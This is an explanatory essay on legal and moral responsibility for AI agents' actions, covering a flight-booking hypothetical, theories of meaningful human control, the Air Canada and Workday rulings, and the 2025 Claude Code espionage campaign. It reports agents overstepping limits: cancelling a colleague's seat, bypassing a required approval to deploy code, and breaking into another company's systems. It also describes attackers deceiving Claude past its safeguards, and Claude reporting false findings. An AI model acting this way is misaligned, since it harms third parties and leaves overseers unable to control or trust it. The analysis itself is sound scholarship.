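# Responsibility for actions taken by AI agents acting under human direction

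## Who directs an AI agent, and what it means to control one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. A person states the task, and the agent chooses and takes the steps. When a step harms somebody, several people and companies have usually contributed to it, and lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these contributors should be held responsible for the harm.

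OpenAI released its first agent in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how it typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser much as a person does, and could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Earlier language models produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Regulation developed around that arrangement. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation holds people responsible for what they control, and that software that decides and acts without approval can break the link between responsibility and control. Who is responsible for an agent's actions therefore depends largely on what "control" means.

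### One trip, from instruction to action

Suppose an employee tells an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for a conference, at her company's discount fare and for under 400 euros. The agent's software places her request below standing instructions that the firm selling the agent wrote beforehand, such as to compare several fares, and adds a list of the tools the AI model may use. It sends all of this to the model, which replies with a first action, such as a search on the airline's website. The software runs the search and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the agent has booked a flight or given up. The software logs the instructions, actions and results throughout.

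What the agent can do at each turn depends on its permissions, which are its accounts, passwords and access rights. It cannot pay without a card number, even if someone instructs it to. If it has the password to the company's travel account, it can do whatever that account allows, whether or not anybody asked.

Now suppose the discount seats have run out. The agent sees in the travel account that a colleague has one, cancels his reservation, books the seat for the employee and tells her that she is flying for 380 euros. She has what she asked for, but nobody asked the agent to cancel the colleague's reservation.

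| Party | In the Lisbon example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the person or organisation that sets the agent to work | The employee, and the company she travels for | The goal and the permissions |
| Model developer: the company that trains the underlying AI model | An AI laboratory | The model, with general rules of conduct trained into it |
| Agent maker: the company that builds the agent product around the model | The firm selling the travel agent | The standing instructions, the tools and usually the log |
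| Platform: the website, host or cloud service on which the agent acts | The airline's booking site | Terms of use, technical limits and its own record of what happened there |
| Person harmed | The colleague | Nothing, and he may have no contract with the firms involved |

One company can fill several of these roles, and sources divide them differently. EU law calls a professional operator a "deployer", whereas Reed and colleagues reserve that word for firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model for a particular use. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven kinds of actor, with separate entries for firms that supply tools and firms that host agent-building services.

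The employee set the goal and left the means to the agent. Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. This distinction is clear in principle, but a stated goal nearly always carries unstated limits on the means. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must return to the user for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. The Lisbon request has the same gaps on a smaller scale, since the employee would have ruled out taking a colleague's seat if she had thought of it.

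People have long delegated work to other people on equally thin instructions. The common law of agency covers people who agree to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A human travel agent fills gaps in the instructions by judging what the client would accept, and can be sued or dismissed for serious mistakes. Reed and colleagues doubt that AI agents are comparable to staff. An AI agent can mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept risks that its user would refuse, and the user has no easy way to tell beforehand that it will. The software also cannot answer for its own actions. The Singapore working group behind the IMDA paper, more than twenty lawyers from government, universities and industry, agreed that AI agents are not legal persons.

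### Whose instructions come first

An agent receives instructions from more than one party, and those instructions can conflict. OpenAI ranks them in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it intends its models to behave. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the levels as root, system, developer and user. The first two belong to OpenAI. A developer is a company building on OpenAI's model. In the Lisbon case, the developer is the agent maker and the user is the employee.

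OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2025) describes a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping a user with a bomb, but the model will generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because his request overrides the default against abuse. Outside the categories that call for a refusal or a limited answer, OpenAI wants the model to obey users and developers.

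*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the February 2025 version of the ranking, which puts "untrusted text" at the bottom. Web pages that an agent reads during a task fall into this class. An instruction on the airline's site to add travel insurance should therefore count as information about the site and carry no authority.

A ranking determines which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows, but cancelling the reservation went against nothing the employee or the agent maker wrote. For acts like this, developers have to rely on general rules about side effects, and on the model applying them to a situation nobody described. The colleague gave no instructions, so he has no place in the ranking, and only rules that other people wrote can protect him.

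### Three questions about an act

Asking whether an agent is "under control" in general seldom gets far, because the same agent can be well supervised in one step and unsupervised in the next. It is easier to take a single act and ask:

- Was it within what a person asked for?
- Could a person have seen it and stopped it?
- Does it trace to someone who understood the system and had power over it?

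The questions about scope and about tracing come from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which concerns weapons that select their own targets. Many scholars and policy-makers had accepted that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but engineers and officials had no detailed account of what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind the decision is the person's own and responds to reasons across a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot go outside fails the requirement about reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as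 part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn both requirements into conditions on its design.

They call the condition about reasons **tracking**. A system tracks if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual, and they borrow it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "this seat belongs to someone else". For the system to track P, two things must hold:

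1. If P were true, the system would register P.
2. If P were false, the system would not register P.

The system's behaviour must also track the reasons of the people concerned, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Good results don't prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. An AI travel agent that would cancel a stranger's booking whenever the cheap seats ran out has the same defect even on days when seats are plentiful, although nobody could find it in that day's log.

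Tracking is therefore more demanding than staying within a request. It is also broader, because the relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than the operator. An agent that refuses an unlawful order can thus still be under meaningful human control. An agent that faithfully serves a bad purpose can be too, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. An investigator can often settle the narrower question of whether an act fell within a request by checking the log, but people can disagree about whose reasons count.

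**Tracing** deals with people who had no control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With autonomous systems, this reasoning applies to several people. A pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance ought to check beforehand that the system will let him do his duty. If he did check and the design still prevented him from doing it, responsibility may trace to the designers. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what it does and accept that others may hold them accountable for it.

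AI agents make this condition hard to meet, because knowledge and power tend to belong to different parties. Reed and colleagues observe that a model developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, while the user knows how it will be used but may not know how it fails. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and the ability to control. In the Lisbon case, the agent maker comes closest to having both, if it gave the agent a way to cancel bookings and required no confirmation. The employer, which let the agent use a shared account, may have understood less.

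The practical question is whether a person can see what an agent is doing and stop it. This question does not come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who warn against relying on it. A person "in the loop" may lack the information or the options to make a difference, like someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Still, a person who cannot observe an act has little chance of preventing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if any part breaks.

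An incident from the Singapore discussions shows how an agent can bypass an approval step. The agent had repaired a fault in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent worked around the requirement and put the change into live use. Approval can also become a formality when the approver is available, because people asked to confirm a stream of sensible suggestions start confirming them without reading them. The working group considered monitoring routine steps and requiring human authorisation for significant ones. An agent might then book the Lisbon flight unattended but need authorisation to cancel another person's seat.

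### When an error is a loss of control

The agent in the Lisbon case did something outside its instructions. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The 2026 International AI Safety Report limits the term to scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different response from lesser failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses similar wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people give up control passively as well as cases where an AI system undermines it.

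The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts created by the UN General Assembly, gives a looser definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under this definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The definition does not consider how hard it would be to regain control. Because it includes the word "reliably", it could also cover a system that people did manage to stop, if they had no good reason to expect that they could. Chin and colleagues go further, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose degrees of it to ordinary AI systems. They also hold that control depends on who has it and at what level, so an employee may lose control of a booking while her company keeps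 control of its travel account.

Nobody lost control in the Lisbon case under the strict definition, because the employee can close the program, the company can change the password, and somebody can find the colleague another seat. Under the panel's definition, the answer would depend on whether the cancellation happened because one confirmation step was missing or because nobody could hold the agent to any limit.

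The choice of definition also affects how people apportion blame for much larger events. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. "No human directed the individual steps", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel called the episode a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this emphasis treats corporate failings as a technical problem and draws attention away from ordinary company liability. Their objection has force wherever the strict definition is not met. If people could stop a system, it is fair to ask why they did not stop it sooner, or why they set it up as they did.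 The technical question still matters, because a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to constrain.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in these disputes. Causal responsibility concerns whose conduct helped cause the outcome, which in the Lisbon case includes nearly everyone in the table and the agent itself. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and normally requires that the person understood the situation and had a real chance to act otherwise. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who must answer for the outcome under the law, usually by paying.

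Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. When a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame, some philosophers call this a "responsibility gap".

Two kinds of liability matter most for agents, though their rules differ between countries. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. To win a negligence claim, the colleague who lost his seat would have to show that a particular party owed him a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused his loss as a result. He might need the agent maker's logs and design documents to show this. Under strict liability, he would not have to prove carelessness, if his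 country's law applied it to this kind of software.

A contract claim is unlikely to help him, because outsiders ordinarily cannot enforce other people's contracts. Intention is also hard to establish. When an agent does as it was told, IMDA explains, existing legal doctrines can "look through" it to the person who gave the instruction. But when it departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act. Here, neither the employee nor anyone at the agent maker meant to take her colleague's seat. A negligence claim can go ahead without such an intention, because it depends on the care people took before the agent acted.

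## Air Canada and Workday: two rulings on companies that let software act for them

In February 2024, a passenger won a negligence claim against Air Canada over wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Five months later, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. Neither product was an AI agent in the full sense, since the chatbot only answered questions and Workday's tools only sorted applicants. But both companies tried to shift responsibility, Air Canada to its chatbot and Workday to its customers.

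### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced fare the airline offers after a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) quotes a screenshot in which the airline's chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

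Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned whether customers could claim it later. In February 2023, the airline conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

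The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Moffatt had no lawyer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. On top of the usual elements of negligence, this required proof that the airline's statement was misleading and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers found all of this proved. Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the two fares add up to $1,640.36 and Rivers used $1,630.36.)

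Air Canada had argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if a person had typed the replies, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

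The decision carries little formal weight. The tribunal handles small claims quickly and informally, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions. A winning party can enforce the tribunal's orders through the Provincial Court, but the tribunal's reasoning does not bind courts. Business Law Today, a magazine for business lawyers, acknowledges that *Moffatt* is "not a court decision" but treats it as a useful reminder to companies.

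Air Canada also argued the case poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, so the case did not test whether a well-drafted contract would have protected it. It provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision leaves open whether an AI model wrote the reply. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because a badly written web page could have done the same thing as the chatbot.

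### Principals, agents and employees

Air Canada's phrase about agents and servants belongs to the common law of agency, in which the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the United States, lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules. Much of it concerns when an agent's act counts as the principal's own.

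The law firm FKKS applies the main doctrines to software. Actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. It can be express, as with a command or a permission setting, or implied, as when a user has repeatedly let an agent do the same kind of task. In the Lisbon example, the employee expressly authorised a booking for under 400 euros. She did not authorise the agent to cancel her colleague's reservation, although the password to the travel account made that possible. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that an agent is allowed to use a power for a narrower range of purposes than the power makes possible.

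Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. The airline in the Lisbon example received a cancellation from someone logged in to the company's account, so it could reasonably assume the company had approved it. The company might have to accept the cancellation, even though nobody there wanted it. A passenger could likewise argue that a chatbot on an airline's website appears to have the airline's authority, though Rivers did not need the doctrine to reach his decision. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the employee learned how the agent had obtained her seat and flew anyway, a court might hold that she had approved the cancellation after the fact.

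Under vicarious liability, employers must also answer for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer itself took every care. If a courier knocks down a cyclist on a delivery round, the courier's employer usually has to pay, but not if the courier had borrowed the van for a private trip. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising someone. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects these doctrines to raise practical questions about which instructions, credentials and system access a company gave an AI agent, and how it presented the agent's authority to outsiders.

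Under the E-SIGN Act, which Congress passed in 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". As Baker McKenzie notes, this lets software bind people but leaves courts to decide when to attribute its actions to them. The Act therefore doesn't settle whether users are bound when an agent buys something they never asked for.

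### Workday as the agent of its customers

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the question was whether a supplier could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that used its software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and been rejected every time. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected 55 minutes later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that he says had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

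Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. According to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of his theories for why the discrimination statutes covered Workday. He amended it, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces those statutes, filed a brief supporting him.

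The statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. Lin rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Congress had defined "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that an outside firm becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the tasks of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview. Workday advertised on its website "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process".

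Lin explained the limits of this theory using the example of a spreadsheet. An employer could sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose email service the employer uses to send the rejections. By contrast, Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

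Lin did not think it mattered that software did this work. She cited a 1982 case in which a firm calculated retirement benefits for an employer using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The firm was liable as the employer's agent. Under Workday's argument, the firm could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyer acknowledged that the employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. She closed this responsibility gap by making the vendor liable. FKKS reads the ruling to mean that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent,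 but the agent Mobley can sue is Workday, a company able to pay damages.

The ruling also departs from the usual picture of an agent working under a principal's control. Workday's customers did not seem to control its tools tightly, and Lin counted this in favour of holding Workday separately liable. She suggested that if they had, holding Workday liable as well as its customers might have been redundant. Her reasoning depends on the wording and purpose of discrimination statutes, so it does not make every AI supplier the agent of its users.

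| Claim or theory | Result in July 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Survived | Customers had allegedly delegated screening to it |
| Workday was an employment agency | Failed | Mobley did not show that it found candidates for employers |
| Workday was an "indirect employer" | No ruling | The agent theory was enough |
| Disparate impact: a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended | Survived | The number and timing of the rejections made it plausible |
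| Intentional discrimination | Failed | Awareness of a harmful effect does not amount to intention |
| Aiding employers' discrimination, under California law | Failed, with permission to amend | Mobley identified no employer that had discriminated |

At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case, so the order did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denied the allegations in August 2024.

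In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which let other applicants opt in. That July she extended it to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. California law later became an issue in the case again. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge said it was "odd" for Workday to claim that the state's civil rights laws did not cover it. *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she allowed the claims under those laws to proceed.

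More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If the evidence supports this, it could damage the underlying case as well as the group claims, because the 2024 ruling assumed that customers had delegated decisions to Workday. No court has yet found Workday liable, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on breaking up the group.

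### Can a program be an agent?

Lin could treat Workday as the agent because it is a company. When a person uses an AI agent directly, the program itself would have to be the agent. The *Restatement* rules this out, because it limits agents to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities with legal rights and obligations. One of its comments reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

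This rule has practical reasons behind it. A program cannot consent to act for anybody, appear in court or pay damages, and it has no legal duties. If a human travel agent had cancelled the colleague's seat without authority, the client could have sued the agent for any loss it caused her, but she cannot sue software. Vicarious liability has a similar problem, because it makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee has committed, and a program with no duty of care has not, strictly speaking, committed one.

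Kolt collects the replies to the *Restatement*. The comment qualifies its position with "at present" and cites only one article in support, from 2000. John Fischer argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one. Matthew Scherer points out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and sometimes to act against their instructions. Shawn Bayern, however, thinks that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Samir Chopra and Laurence White take a middle position, arguing that the case for applying agency law grows with a system's autonomy.

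A court can borrow the rules by analogy without settling this dispute. It can ask whether a company would have been liable if an employee had done the same thing, and ignore the rules about the agent's own duties. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin support the principle behind this approach, which is that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The choice of rule matters most when the company has been careful. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care over its chatbot, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. That airline could still lose if its chatbot were treated like a careless employee.

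The analogy is weakest for acts that nobody authorised. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so Simon Chesterman argues that agency law stops being useful where an AI system's autonomy causes the most trouble. Matthew Oliver adds that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their software. The rule about careless selection and supervision can still make an operator liable, because it concerns the operator's own conduct. An employer that gave an agent unrestricted access to a shared travel account could be negligent even though it never authorised the cancellation.

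### Kolt's comparison with human agents

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to work out what can go wrong when someone acts on another person's behalf. Kolt does not argue that courts should apply agency law directly to AI agents.

Human and AI agents raise many of the same problems. People who hire an agent often cannot judge its competence beforehand or the quality of its work afterwards. A human agent must therefore tell the principal about facts that matter, but that duty is hard to impose on an AI agent when researchers cannot reliably establish what it "knows". Instructions to both kinds of agent are incomplete, and Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask for clarification more often.

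The duty of loyalty fits AI agents less well. Human agents usually betray their principals out of self-interest, and the evidence that AI agents have self-interest is limited but growing. Even without self-interest, an AI agent can work against its user, for example by using confidential information for marketing. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. Some AI agents can also create other agents, and it is unclear whether those should report to the user or only to the agent that created them.

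Remedies that work on human agents often don't work on AI agents. Bonuses and profit shares motivate people, but an AI agent has no use for money, and programming it to want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. AI agents also often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, as in Kolt's example of a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation. Supervision is difficult when software works faster than people can follow, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a program. An operator can shut one down, but doing so causes considerable harm if its business has come to depend on the program.

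These failures are less serious for liability than they first appear, because fines and damages still affect companies. Kolt proposes allocating liability by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Air Canada is an easy case because it ran the website and could have corrected the chatbot. Responsibility for a screening tool is harder to divide if Workday designs it and each employer configures it.

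Kolt is less sure about two other rules. The *Restatement* limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, which may be too narrow for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Whether a harm counted as foreseeable would depend largely on how generally a court described it. The firm that sold the Lisbon agent may not have foreseen that the agent would cancel this colleague's seat, but it could have foreseen that an agent with access to a shared account might change other people's bookings. Agency law also expects more care from agents with special skills. Applied to AI, that rule might discourage the richest developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less money to make them safe.

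## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out with Claude Code

An operator can also use an agent to cause harm deliberately, which nobody did in the Air Canada and Lisbon examples. In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems and steal data. The hackers were the operators, and Anthropic was both the agent maker and the model developer, because Claude Code runs on Anthropic's own model, Claude.

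### What the agent did and what people decided

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about the purpose of the work.

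Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made these decisions:

- which organisations to target
- whether to move from studying a target's systems to attacking them
- whether to use the passwords that the agent had collected
- which data to take and keep

In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. In one sequence it describes, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

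It is unclear what the 80 to 90 percent figure measures, because Anthropic's report applies it to "tactical work" while its announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people had done beforehand. A figure for tactical work presumably excludes that labour. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, but added that "you still need a human operator".

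The operators also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

### Controlled by whom?

The hackers largely controlled the agent. It was doing what they had asked when it broke into the targets, and they could stop an attack by withholding approval. Responsibility also traces easily to them, since they knew what they were doing and had built the system to do it. Their bad purpose does not rule out meaningful human control under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. The false reports made Claude less reliable, but the hackers could still direct it.

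Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the campaign, and it had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, but neither measure prevented the attacks. Anthropic could stop the attacks by closing the hackers' accounts, but only after it had noticed them. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. In the record of that hearing, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he says that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, so some may have stayed in use during that time. In Chin and colleagues' loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, Anthropic could intervene throughout, but at first it had not sensed the attacks.

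Calling the agent "controlled" is therefore incomplete without specifying who controlled it. The hackers did, but for up to two weeks Anthropic did not control what they used it for. The organisations under attack never controlled it and had only their own defences. Loss of control also depends on whose control is meant. Nobody lost control in the strict sense, because both the hackers and Anthropic could shut the operation down. Under the UN panel's looser definition, Anthropic could not "reliably" constrain its own product, but the hackers could direct it well enough for their purposes.

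The hackers' control is enough to make them responsible for the intrusions. Anthropic may also be at fault, because a company can be at fault for failing to keep control it should have had.

### Headlines and doubts about the autonomy

In its announcement, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Some news outlets repeated this description or strengthened it. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's statement on 14 November that the attackers had used AI "to execute the cyberattacks themselves". The Fox Business headline *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* omitted "substantial" and any other qualification.

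Other headlines were more careful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) attributed the claim to Anthropic and treated the AI as something the hackers used. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* did the same and reported the Chinese embassy's denial that China was involved. The full headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) includes the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". But three weeks later, a chairman who had signed the committee's letters told the hearing that such campaigns could now run "with little to no human interaction".

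All these headlines blamed people in China, so they differed mainly over how much the AI had done. Anthropic's own announcement at first exaggerated the AI's speed, saying that it made thousands of requests per second. A correction the next day changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

Several security specialists doubted that the operation was highly autonomous. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, called it "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, accepted that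 the attacks were trivial but thought critics were overlooking the main point, that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

Critics also complained that they could not check the claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise an attack. Klein told CyberScoop Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had really accelerated.

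The hackers' working hours give the sceptics some support. Klein said that the hackers mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, a pattern that Anthropic counted among the signs of a link to China. The pattern also suggests that the agent did little without them. But these doubts concern one campaign in 2025 and are little guide to what agents could do by the time of the Hugging Face intrusion the following summer.

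The exact percentage of the work that Claude did hardly matters for the hackers' responsibility, because they chose the victims and approved the attacks. It matters more for Anthropic's, because the more Claude did, the larger the part Anthropic's product played in the harm and the less Claude Code resembled an ordinary tool.

### When a supplier should have known

A ban in a usage policy shows that a developer did not approve of a misuse, but not whether the developer should have prevented it. American regulators have taken both sides of a similar dispute over a much less dangerous product.

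Rytr sells an AI writing service with more than 40 functions, one of which wrote customer reviews from a few words of input. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC said that the function's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Rytr agreed to settle, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

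The deception charge was that Rytr had supplied its customers with the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but the manufacturer was still liable because it had given them the means to deceive their customers.

Two of the FTC's commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson argued that the doctrine had traditionally covered only misleading marketing material and products that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose. Someone could use Rytr's function to draft an honest review. He wrote that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to break the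 law. Otherwise, he argued, the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils and paper.

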